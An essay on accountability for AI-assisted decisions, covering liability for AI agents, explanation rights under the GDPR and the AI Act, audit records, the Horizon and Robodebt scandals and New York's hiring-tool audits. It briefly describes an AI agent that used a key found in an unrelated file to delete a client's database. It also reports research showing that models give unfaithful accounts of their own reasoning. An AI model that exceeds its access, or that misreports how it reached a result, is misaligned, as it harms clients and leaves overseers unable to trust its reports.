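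In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a party "knew" when only software was trading. A trading firm's program had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. The majority looked at the knowledge of the programmer who had written the pricing rules, found that he had not known of any mistake, and held that the exchange had no right to cancel. That test works for a program that follows written rules, but less well for an AI agent, because no programmer decides in advance what price the agent will accept.

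### The proposal to treat an AI agent as its deployer's agent

Contract rules determine whether a deal is binding, but not who pays when an agent harms an outsider. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the law treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Their proposal builds on Schneier's comparison of AI agents with human employees.

The proposal would make the most difference where the deployer had been careful. If software is only a tool, an injured outsider who relies on negligence has to show that the deployer itself was careless. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence even if the employer was careful. To apply this to software, a court could ask whether a person who took the same action would have been negligent. A person who found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a client's database would almost certainly have been negligent.

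It is less clear who the deployer is. PocketOS set the agent to work, but Cursor built it and Anthropic supplied the model. If PocketOS is the deployer, the rule gives its customers an obvious party to claim from, but it may leave a small firm to pay for design choices that it could not inspect. The rule would be fairer if the deployer could recover part of the money from the companies that made those choices, and if their contracts could not entirely exclude such recovery. The rule also fits businesses better than private users, who rarely have insurance or a way to test an agent.

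The proposal would also make permission prompts less useful as a legal defence. If a company is liable for its agent's acts as it is for an employee's, an outsider's claim does not depend on whether a member of staff clicked "approve". The company would then have little reason to show its staff 200 prompts a day merely to shift the blame to them.

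## Records, explanations and appeals for the person affected

The courier now has a letter refusing her loan. To get the decision changed, she has to learn that a score was involved, find out why it was low, see the evidence and reach someone who can approve the loan. She can get stuck at any of these steps, often because of the design of a letter, form or database.

### Learning that AI was used

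Under the GDPR, a bank that makes solely automated decisions must tell applicants so when it collects their data. The courier's only notice may therefore have come weeks before the refusal, in a privacy policy she accepted to reach the next page.

Article 26 of the AI Act will add a broader duty in December 2027. Deployers of systems listed in Annex III will have to inform people when such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The bank will therefore have to notify the courier even if a clerk takes a real part in the decision. The article does not specify where the notice must appear. A line in the refusal letter, with a link for requesting reasons, would reach her when she can use it.

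### The explanation she can demand

The leading European ruling on explanations arose after a phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that she had not received enough information. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, so CK went back to court.

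An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the data about her, the formula, the value the firm had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert thought the firm should also list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK, whose credit had been profiled, can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the duty to explain applies however complex the system is. For a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

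An explanation of this last kind can be very useful. Suppose the bank writes that it would have approved the loan if the courier had earned €2,400 a month instead of €1,900. If she does earn €2,400, she knows the bank used the wrong figure. But several other changes might each have led to approval, and the bank chooses which one to mention. If her postcode also lowered the score, a letter that mentioned only her income would be accurate but would hide the more questionable factor.

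Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a firm which considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws like Austria's, which excluded access as a general rule whenever a trade secret was at stake. A firm therefore cannot decide its own secrecy claim, but the courier depends on a regulator having the time and skill to examine a scoring model. CK waited more than five years between the first court's ruling and the Court of Justice's.

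### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to an explanation in CK covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to this explanation.

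It is unclear whether the courier can use Article 86 before December 2027, because the article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but relies on the same definition of a high-risk system. The article also does not entitle her to a new decision. Its main advantage is that the bank has to explain both how the score works and what the clerk did with it, which the bank can do honestly only if it kept a record.

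### Whether a model's account of itself is evidence

A bank can use a language model to write its refusal letters. If the model is given only the applicant's file and the word "decline", it will probably produce a plausible reason, such as a courier's irregular income, whether or not that affected the score.

Even a model that made the assessment itself may not accurately explain how it did so. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the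 researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) found more favourable results. They trained models to choose between options such as loans or flats according to randomly assigned weights, for instance on how much natural light matters. The models could then report those weights with moderate accuracy, and further training improved their reports. The models in all these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse. In practice, accurate accounts are hard to tell from invented ones because both can read equally well.

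A generated explanation is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that the bank can test. If the letter gives irregular income as the reason, the bank can smooth out the income figures, run the same version of the model again and see whether the result changes. A clerk may also write down a reason she thought of after the decision, but a court can question her about it. Nobody can cross-examine an AI process, as Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, a report on American federal courts.

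### What a record must hold

An investigator needs more than the score and the clerk's name to reconstruct the refusal. The table lists what the bank would have to store. Its last column compares this with Article 12 of the AI Act, which sets specific minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification systems.

| What to store | What it helps to establish | Minimum for biometric identification |
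|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model and screen, and the cut-off | Which rules applied that day | The reference database |
| Inputs and the source of each | Whether her income was wrong | Inputs that led to a match |
| Output, with any warnings | What the system recommended | Not listed |
| What the overseer saw, and in what order | Whether the clerk could notice the error | Not listed |
| Time spent on the file, and that day's caseload | Whether she could have read it | Start and end of each use |
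| Confirmation or override, with the reason | Who exercised judgement, and how | Identity of the people who checked the match |

For credit scoring and other high-risk uses, Article 12 requires only that the system can automatically log events relevant to detecting risks, identifying substantial modifications and monitoring how it works in use. A log could serve all these purposes without recording what was on the clerk's screen when she refused the courier.

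Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Banks keep theirs under the record-keeping rules of financial services law. Six months is short for harm that takes time to appear. The patient with the missed lung tumour learned of it after fourteen months. A hospital that kept its AI logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the most useful evidence by then.

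A bank may be able to reproduce a conventional credit score if it keeps the inputs and the old model. A system that generates text can give different answers to the same question, and its provider may withdraw the version that the bank used, so the bank has to store the output as well. It should also protect the record against later changes, or at least log who made them.

### Records that expose staff

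The same record can help managers watch and blame their staff. If the bank stores only the clerk's name, the word "confirmed" and a time of six seconds, it can easily use her as a moral crumple zone. Adding her caseload, the target she was working to and the name of the manager who set the cut-off makes the record fairer to her and more useful to the courier, whose complaint may really be about the target.

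Staff who expect a record to be used against them may change how they work, as radiologists did slightly in the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. A clerk could protect herself by pasting "file reviewed, score appropriate" into every reason box, which would make the entries worthless as evidence.

Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this requirement does not limit what managers may do with the logs. Employers could show managers only team averages and open individual entries only when somebody complains. That would make it harder to spot a clerk who makes exceptions only for people like herself, so someone outside her line of management would still need to see individual figures.

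### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the people who ran its local branches, over shortfalls that appeared in Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon evidence (Mayer Brown, 2025). There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years.

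The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. David Allen Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, quotes the classic form of this presumption, that "mechanical instruments were in order". A subpostmaster could in principle rebut it by pointing to a fault in Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that would have revealed one.

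Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, but didn't get what they needed to test the system. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. By then, a civil court hearing claims from 555 subpostmasters had found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could alter branch accounts remotely. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions.

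Misra needed evidence of a fault to defeat the presumption, but she needed the records to find the fault. The courier could face the same problem in a dispute with her bank, though with much less at stake. If she says the score is wrong, the bank can answer that she has not shown any error, while keeping the inputs, the model and the complaint history to itself. The EU's new rules address this problem in product liability claims by letting courts order disclosure and apply a presumption against a defendant who ignores the order.

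### Reform of the presumption

England and Wales once had a stricter rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that nobody had misused the computer and that it had either worked properly or had only faults that did not affect the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the law. In February 2026, a group of peers tried to restore section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill (Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

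The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants. But according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, she feared that a full return to section 69 could bring the criminal courts to a standstill because it would also cover text messages, emails and printouts of medical records. She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence. The peers withdrew their amendment.

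By 10 March, peers understood that the government would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, and one of them complained that this left the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system behind the evidence (Hansard). The bill became law on 8 May. In June, while discussing expert witnesses, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption is also part of the common law, so new rules could probably require notice and disclosure but not abolish it. It appears to remain in force as of December 2026.

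Disclosure would probably matter more to someone in Misra's position than the wording of the presumption. Under a rule like section 69, the Post Office might have had an employee testify that Horizon was working. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. A credit score, for example, can be wrong about the courier even when the software runs exactly as its developers intended, so proof that the computer was "operating properly" would not help her.

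A draft rule for US federal courts would set a more suitable test. Anyone who offers AI output in place of expert testimony would have to prove that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. They would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, and they would have to notify the other side in advance. Furman reports that the advisory committee revised the draft in May 2026 but put off recommending it.

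### Reaching someone with the power to change the result

Suppose the courier obtains her data and finds that the bank recorded her income as €1,900 instead of €2,400. Article 22 of the GDPR normally lets her contest the refusal before a person, but only if the decision was solely automated. EU consumer credit rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, let borrowers ask for a human review whenever automated processing played a part in assessing their creditworthiness. But these rules protect consumers, and the courier wants the van for her business, so she may have only the bank's own complaints procedure.

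The design of the complaints procedure largely determines whether a complaint is worth making. A form with a fixed list of grounds may not let the person affected say that her accounts were misread. A chat window may never connect her to a person. If she reaches a reviewer, he may see the same score in the same red type that the clerk saw, and he may need a manager's signature to depart from it. He is then repeating the clerk's task with an extra reason to agree, since a colleague has already refused her.

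The bank could instead have the reviewer record a view on the courier's statement and documents before he sees a score recalculated with the corrected income. Recording a view first brought only a small gain by itself in Green and Chen's experiments. The new evidence probably matters more, because neither the model nor the clerk had it.

### How many people appeal

Some of the best data on appeals comes from American health insurance, though it covers refusals made both with and without AI. According to the health research organisation KFF, insurers in Medicare Advantage, a programme for older and disabled people, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7 per cent of those they reconsidered. In plans sold through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, people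 appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims, and insurers reversed 44 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

The Medicare figures imply about 306,000 reversals and about 2.8 million refusals that nobody appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is a poor guide to how many of the other refusals were wrong. But if just 11 per cent of them were, about as many mistakes went uncorrected as were corrected on appeal. A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have since sent in a missing document.

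Even with a better model, applicants still need individual appeals to supply facts that nobody asked for and to oblige someone at the bank to answer them. Appeals work worst for people who don't know they have grounds, can't spare the time or fear annoying an institution they depend on. A bank can lower these barriers by listing the inputs in the refusal letter and letting the applicant correct them there. It should not treat few appeals as evidence that its refusals are sound.

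### Repairing the outcome

An explanation can also lead people to act against their own goals. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that when people face large, hard-to-reverse choices, such as choosing a career, AI systems can give them the appearance of a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to understand, question and revise it. Research on "recourse" looks for changes that would get a person a better result, but it usually takes the desired result as given. If the bank tells the courier that a steady salary would raise her score, she might give up the business she wanted the loan to expand.

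Ji's argument is conceptual, and it fits a career choice better than a loan application because the courier already knows what she wants. But an appeal that leads back to the same score resembles Ji's illusion, because she goes through the steps of contesting a decision that the reviewer is unlikely to change.

Ji also calls for "counterfactual reparation", which means acknowledging and repairing the alternatives people lost when an AI-guided process failed them. A late approval cannot bring back the courier's lost delivery contract, so the bank could handle urgent appeals first or compensate her for the delay. It also has to correct her income figure at its source and tell any credit agency that received the wrong one. Otherwise, the next lender's system may refuse her for the same reason.

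## Audits and investigations of a whole system

If the courier wins her appeal, the bank corrects one refusal. The score may still be wrong for thousands of other self-employed applicants, and nobody can learn that from her file alone.

### Faults that one case cannot reveal

Suppose the bank refuses 20 per cent of salaried applicants and 23 per cent of self-employed applicants who are just as likely to repay. Each refusal can look reasonable by itself. An analyst who compares 100 applicants from each group cannot tell the gap from chance, because the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the margin is about 1.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

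A faulty update is equally hard for one clerk to notice. If a new version of the model raises the refusal rate from 20 to 24 per cent, a clerk who handles forty files a day sees nine or ten refusals instead of eight, a difference that could be due to chance. A bank that makes 5,000 decisions a week sees about 1,200 refusals instead of 1,000, far more than chance would explain.

An override rate can hide careless review even when it covers many files, as the earlier example of two clerks with 39 overrides each showed for a smaller number. Suppose a reviewer approves 98 per cent of 5,000 outputs and overrides the other 100. She may be checking good advice carefully, or overriding poor advice more or less at random.

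| | Good advice, careful review | Poor advice, careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs she overrides | 90 | 10 |
| Right outputs she overrides | 10 | 90 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 580 |
| Planted errors she catches, out of 100 | About 90 | About 2 |

Planted errors distinguish the two cases and help the bank estimate how often the system is wrong. If the careful reviewer catches 90 per cent of the planted errors, and 90 of her real overrides are correct, the system probably made about 100 errors (90 divided by 0.9). For the careless reviewer, with 10 correct overrides and a 2 per cent catch rate, the estimate is 500 (10 divided by 0.02), though a rate based on catching only two planted errors is very imprecise.

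Both estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A mistyped income is probably easier to spot than a score slightly too low, so the bank should also have experienced staff decide a random sample of real files from scratch.

### From impact assessment to investigation

The table lists five kinds of check in the order in which they normally happen.

| Check | Who does it | What they can see | What can follow |
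|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Deployer, before first use | Its own plans and the provider's instructions | Changes to the plan, notice to an authority |
| Monitoring | Deployer and provider | Their own logs, and whatever they share | Repair, return to an old version, suspension |
| Independent audit | Outside auditor, often paid by the audited firm | Whatever the law or contract allows | Published results, sometimes penalties |
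| Incident report | Provider, to a national authority | The authority can demand documents and data | Corrective measures, withdrawal from the market |
| Investigation after harm | Safety board, public inquiry or court | Evidence it can compel | Recommendations, compensation, prosecution |

Article 27 of the AI Act requires an impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use high-risk systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. For these uses, the duty starts in December 2027. The courier's bank will have to describe how it will use the score, whom it will affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The bank must send the results to a national authority but, unlike an agency under Green's proposal, it does not need approval. The Act does not require a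 private bank to publish the assessment.

Canada's federal departments must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they launch an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Good answers about safeguards reduce the score by 15 per cent, so a project that scores 55 per cent can drop from the third level to the second, where the system may decide without a human. The department answers the questionnaire itself, so it has a reason to overstate its safeguards.

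An assessment made before launch is a prediction, and monitoring shows whether it was right. The bank can track override rates by clerk, applicant group and model version, and decide beforehand what change will trigger a closer look. Before an update, it can run the old and new versions on the same 5,000 files. If the results differ on 250, staff can read those files before the new version affects anybody. The AI Act requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform in use. A provider could notice that refusals rose at ten banks after the same update, but only if the banks share their figures.

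An independent auditor's access limits what they can find. An auditor with a table of outcomes can compare refusal rates, and one with a test account can submit invented applicants. Planting errors to test a bank's clerks requires access to the clerks and their workflow. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's audit law for hiring tools does not specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole decision process. An audit of the tool alone would miss a recruiter who overrides it only for some applicants.

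Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must also investigate the incident and correct the problem. As with the right to an explanation in Article 86, it is unclear whether this duty applies before December 2027.

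A crash is easy to recognise as an incident. Unlawful discrimination in lending may also count as one, but somebody has to compare many applicants to find it, so a bank that does no monitoring will have little to report.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt shows how long a faulty system can stay in use when people challenge it one case at a time. It only compared records and did some arithmetic, without any machine learning. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme.

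The Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the reported period. But the law based each payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no income. Averaging the year's income assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$200, the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, although the person owes nothing. The policy scholar Peter Whiteford warned about this in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken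 Robodebt debts*.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to remove staff from most cases. From September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week.

Recipients now had to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Nobody had tested the screens with users. People who logged in and confirmed a correct annual income got no warning that the system would average it and charge them a debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so the department could have expected to average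 the income of most of the others. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. It could also add a 10 per cent penalty to a debt.

Several checks failed to stop the scheme:

- In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging.
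- In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent complaints body, reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Department staff had contributed a good deal to the report, and ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.
- The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme, but never took delivery of its critical report.
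- In 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department that had requested the advice never had it finalised.

Tribunal members also set aside some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The Department of Human Services followed these rulings in those cases but kept averaging other recipients' incomes. It could have appealed, but The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the commission's finding that an appeal would have made the cases public. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so recipients with the same problem could not easily learn that someone else had won.

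Robodebt ended only after two recipients went to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings. In the second, the government settled in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The budget package that included the scheme was expected to save A$1.7 billion. Under a later class-action settlement, about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, with payments due before the end of 2026 (AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

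### Reforms since Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations and business rules that independent experts can inspect. It also proposed a body with the power to audit the systems, and a way to publish important first-level tribunal rulings. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

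Progress on regulating automated decision-making has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in September to implement the recommendations on a legal framework and an auditing body. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as before parliament.

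Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of the most severe automated penalties for Australian benefit recipients would resume in late October. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. The responsible department says it is changing the software and improving training, but advocates object that it has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions.

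### Blame-free investigation and fault-finding in court

Under international aviation rules, accident investigators work to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. They can therefore examine a pilot's mistake, a confusing display and an airline's rosters together, as the NTSB did with Uber's car, operator and safety management. A court has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular defendant breached a particular duty. A settlement can also end the case before anyone finds out what went wrong, as the department hoped would happen in the first Robodebt case.

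Blame-free investigators depend on people who want to explain what happened, and they usually cannot order anyone to change anything. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the threat of losing in court finally ended the use of income averaging. The royal commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, so an inquiry that promised never to blame anybody would have been a poor response.

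The royal commission combined the two approaches. It issued 180 notices to produce documents, heard 115 witnesses, recommended changes across government and, in a sealed chapter, referred individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings. Australian law generally prevents anyone from using a witness's own evidence to a royal commission against that witness in court. This protects people who speak openly, but prosecutors can still rely on other evidence.

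### What an AI investigation needs

An investigation of the bank's score would need the version the bank used when it refused the courier. Until a provider has told the authorities, Article 73 bars it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes of an incident. If the system is still harming people, the provider should keep an exact copy and repair the live version. If the bank uses a cloud service, it may have no copy of its own, so its contract should require the provider to keep one.

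Investigators also need access to the provider, since the bank may not know why the score changed. The AI Act gives authorities access to documentation and data, and to source code under stricter conditions. Internal test results and earlier complaints may be more useful than the code, because they could show whether the provider knew that the score was unreliable for self-employed people.

An interface replay reconstructs what the overseer saw, in the same order and at the same speed. Investigators could show the courier's file to 12 other clerks, mixed in with ordinary files and under the same time pressure, without telling them the outcome. If nine of them also confirm the refusal, disciplining the original clerk is unlikely to prevent the next mistake, but if only one does, the original clerk's conduct needs a closer look. Withholding the outcome also guards against hindsight, because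 a warning in grey type looks obvious to anyone who already knows that it mattered.

Staff often notice faults before investigators arrive, but may fear losing their jobs if they report them. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Bank clerks have no equivalent, although since August 2026 EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Those rules are less useful to a clerk who has seen a confusing screen but no breach. The Robodebt commission recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback. Requiring managers to review and respond to that feedback would cover such cases.

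### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how often it scores them above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an *impact ratio*. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

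For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audit results. They found 116 audits published by early November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law does not cover all of it.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. *Null Compliance* (2024) finds that a missing audit does not prove a violation. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters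 give more weight to something else, whether or not they do.

More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found (53 per cent) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The others are weak evidence of fairness, because 83 per cent of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selects *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

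*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, the ratio would be 0.53 if they were all women the tool rejected, or 1.2 if they were all women it selected. Under the first of these extreme assumptions, 70 per cent of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

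Some audits revealed even less because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers. A pooled audit may contain few or none of the decisions made by the employer that publishes it. The law also permits test data when real data are scarce, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. For tools that produce scores, *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that counting people above the median cannot reliably detect bias. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of their rates is 1, which indicates no disparity. But an employer that interviews only the 20 highest scorers will interview no women if those 20 are all men.

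Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement up to June 2025. When auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The city has agreed to most of the recommended improvements, according to DLA Piper.

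These studies show that the law produced few audits, many of them poor, but do not measure whether employers discriminated less. An employer could have abandoned a biased tool after a private audit, and researchers who collect published reports would not know.

### Illinois and the largest developers

Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty (2026)). The act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose their safety practices and report serious safety incidents, and it protects staff who raise concerns. Unlike the California and New York laws on which it is modelled, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)).

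The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its audit requirement starts a year later and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

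These audits check developers' compliance, so they would not reveal whether a bank's clerks approve a model's recommendations without reading them. But a fixed revenue threshold avoids one weakness of the New York law, because a company with $2 billion in revenue cannot escape the requirement by describing its recruiters' role differently.

### Cost, independence and box-ticking

Audits cost small organisations more per decision. If an audit costs €40,000, a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a year pays 40 cents for each, while a lender that makes 500 pays €80. Illinois exempts smaller developers, and New York lets employers share data, but sharing made New York's audits less informative about any single employer. A better compromise might be for organisations to share an audit of the model, then each run a cheap local check with planted errors and a sample of real files.

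Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that choose and pay them. One New York auditor reported whether tools "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. A regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also require auditors to send it their findings directly, so that a client could not refuse delivery of a critical report the way the Australian government did. Public funding does not guarantee independence either, since the Ombudsman relied on the department it was investigating. A second review of published audits, like the one by the Comptroller's staff, can help expose poor work regardless of who paid for the audits.

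Critics are right to call an audit box-ticking when the law requires a report but attaches no consequence to a bad result. They call it audit washing when a company uses such a report to make a flawed system look safe. Lawmakers could require follow-up whenever a result crosses a threshold, though companies might then search for the data that give the best ratio. Auditors can make this harder by choosing the data themselves and settling on the method before they see the results. They can also vary the planted errors from year to year. If every planted error is a mistyped income, the bank's clerks will learn to check incomes and may miss other errors.
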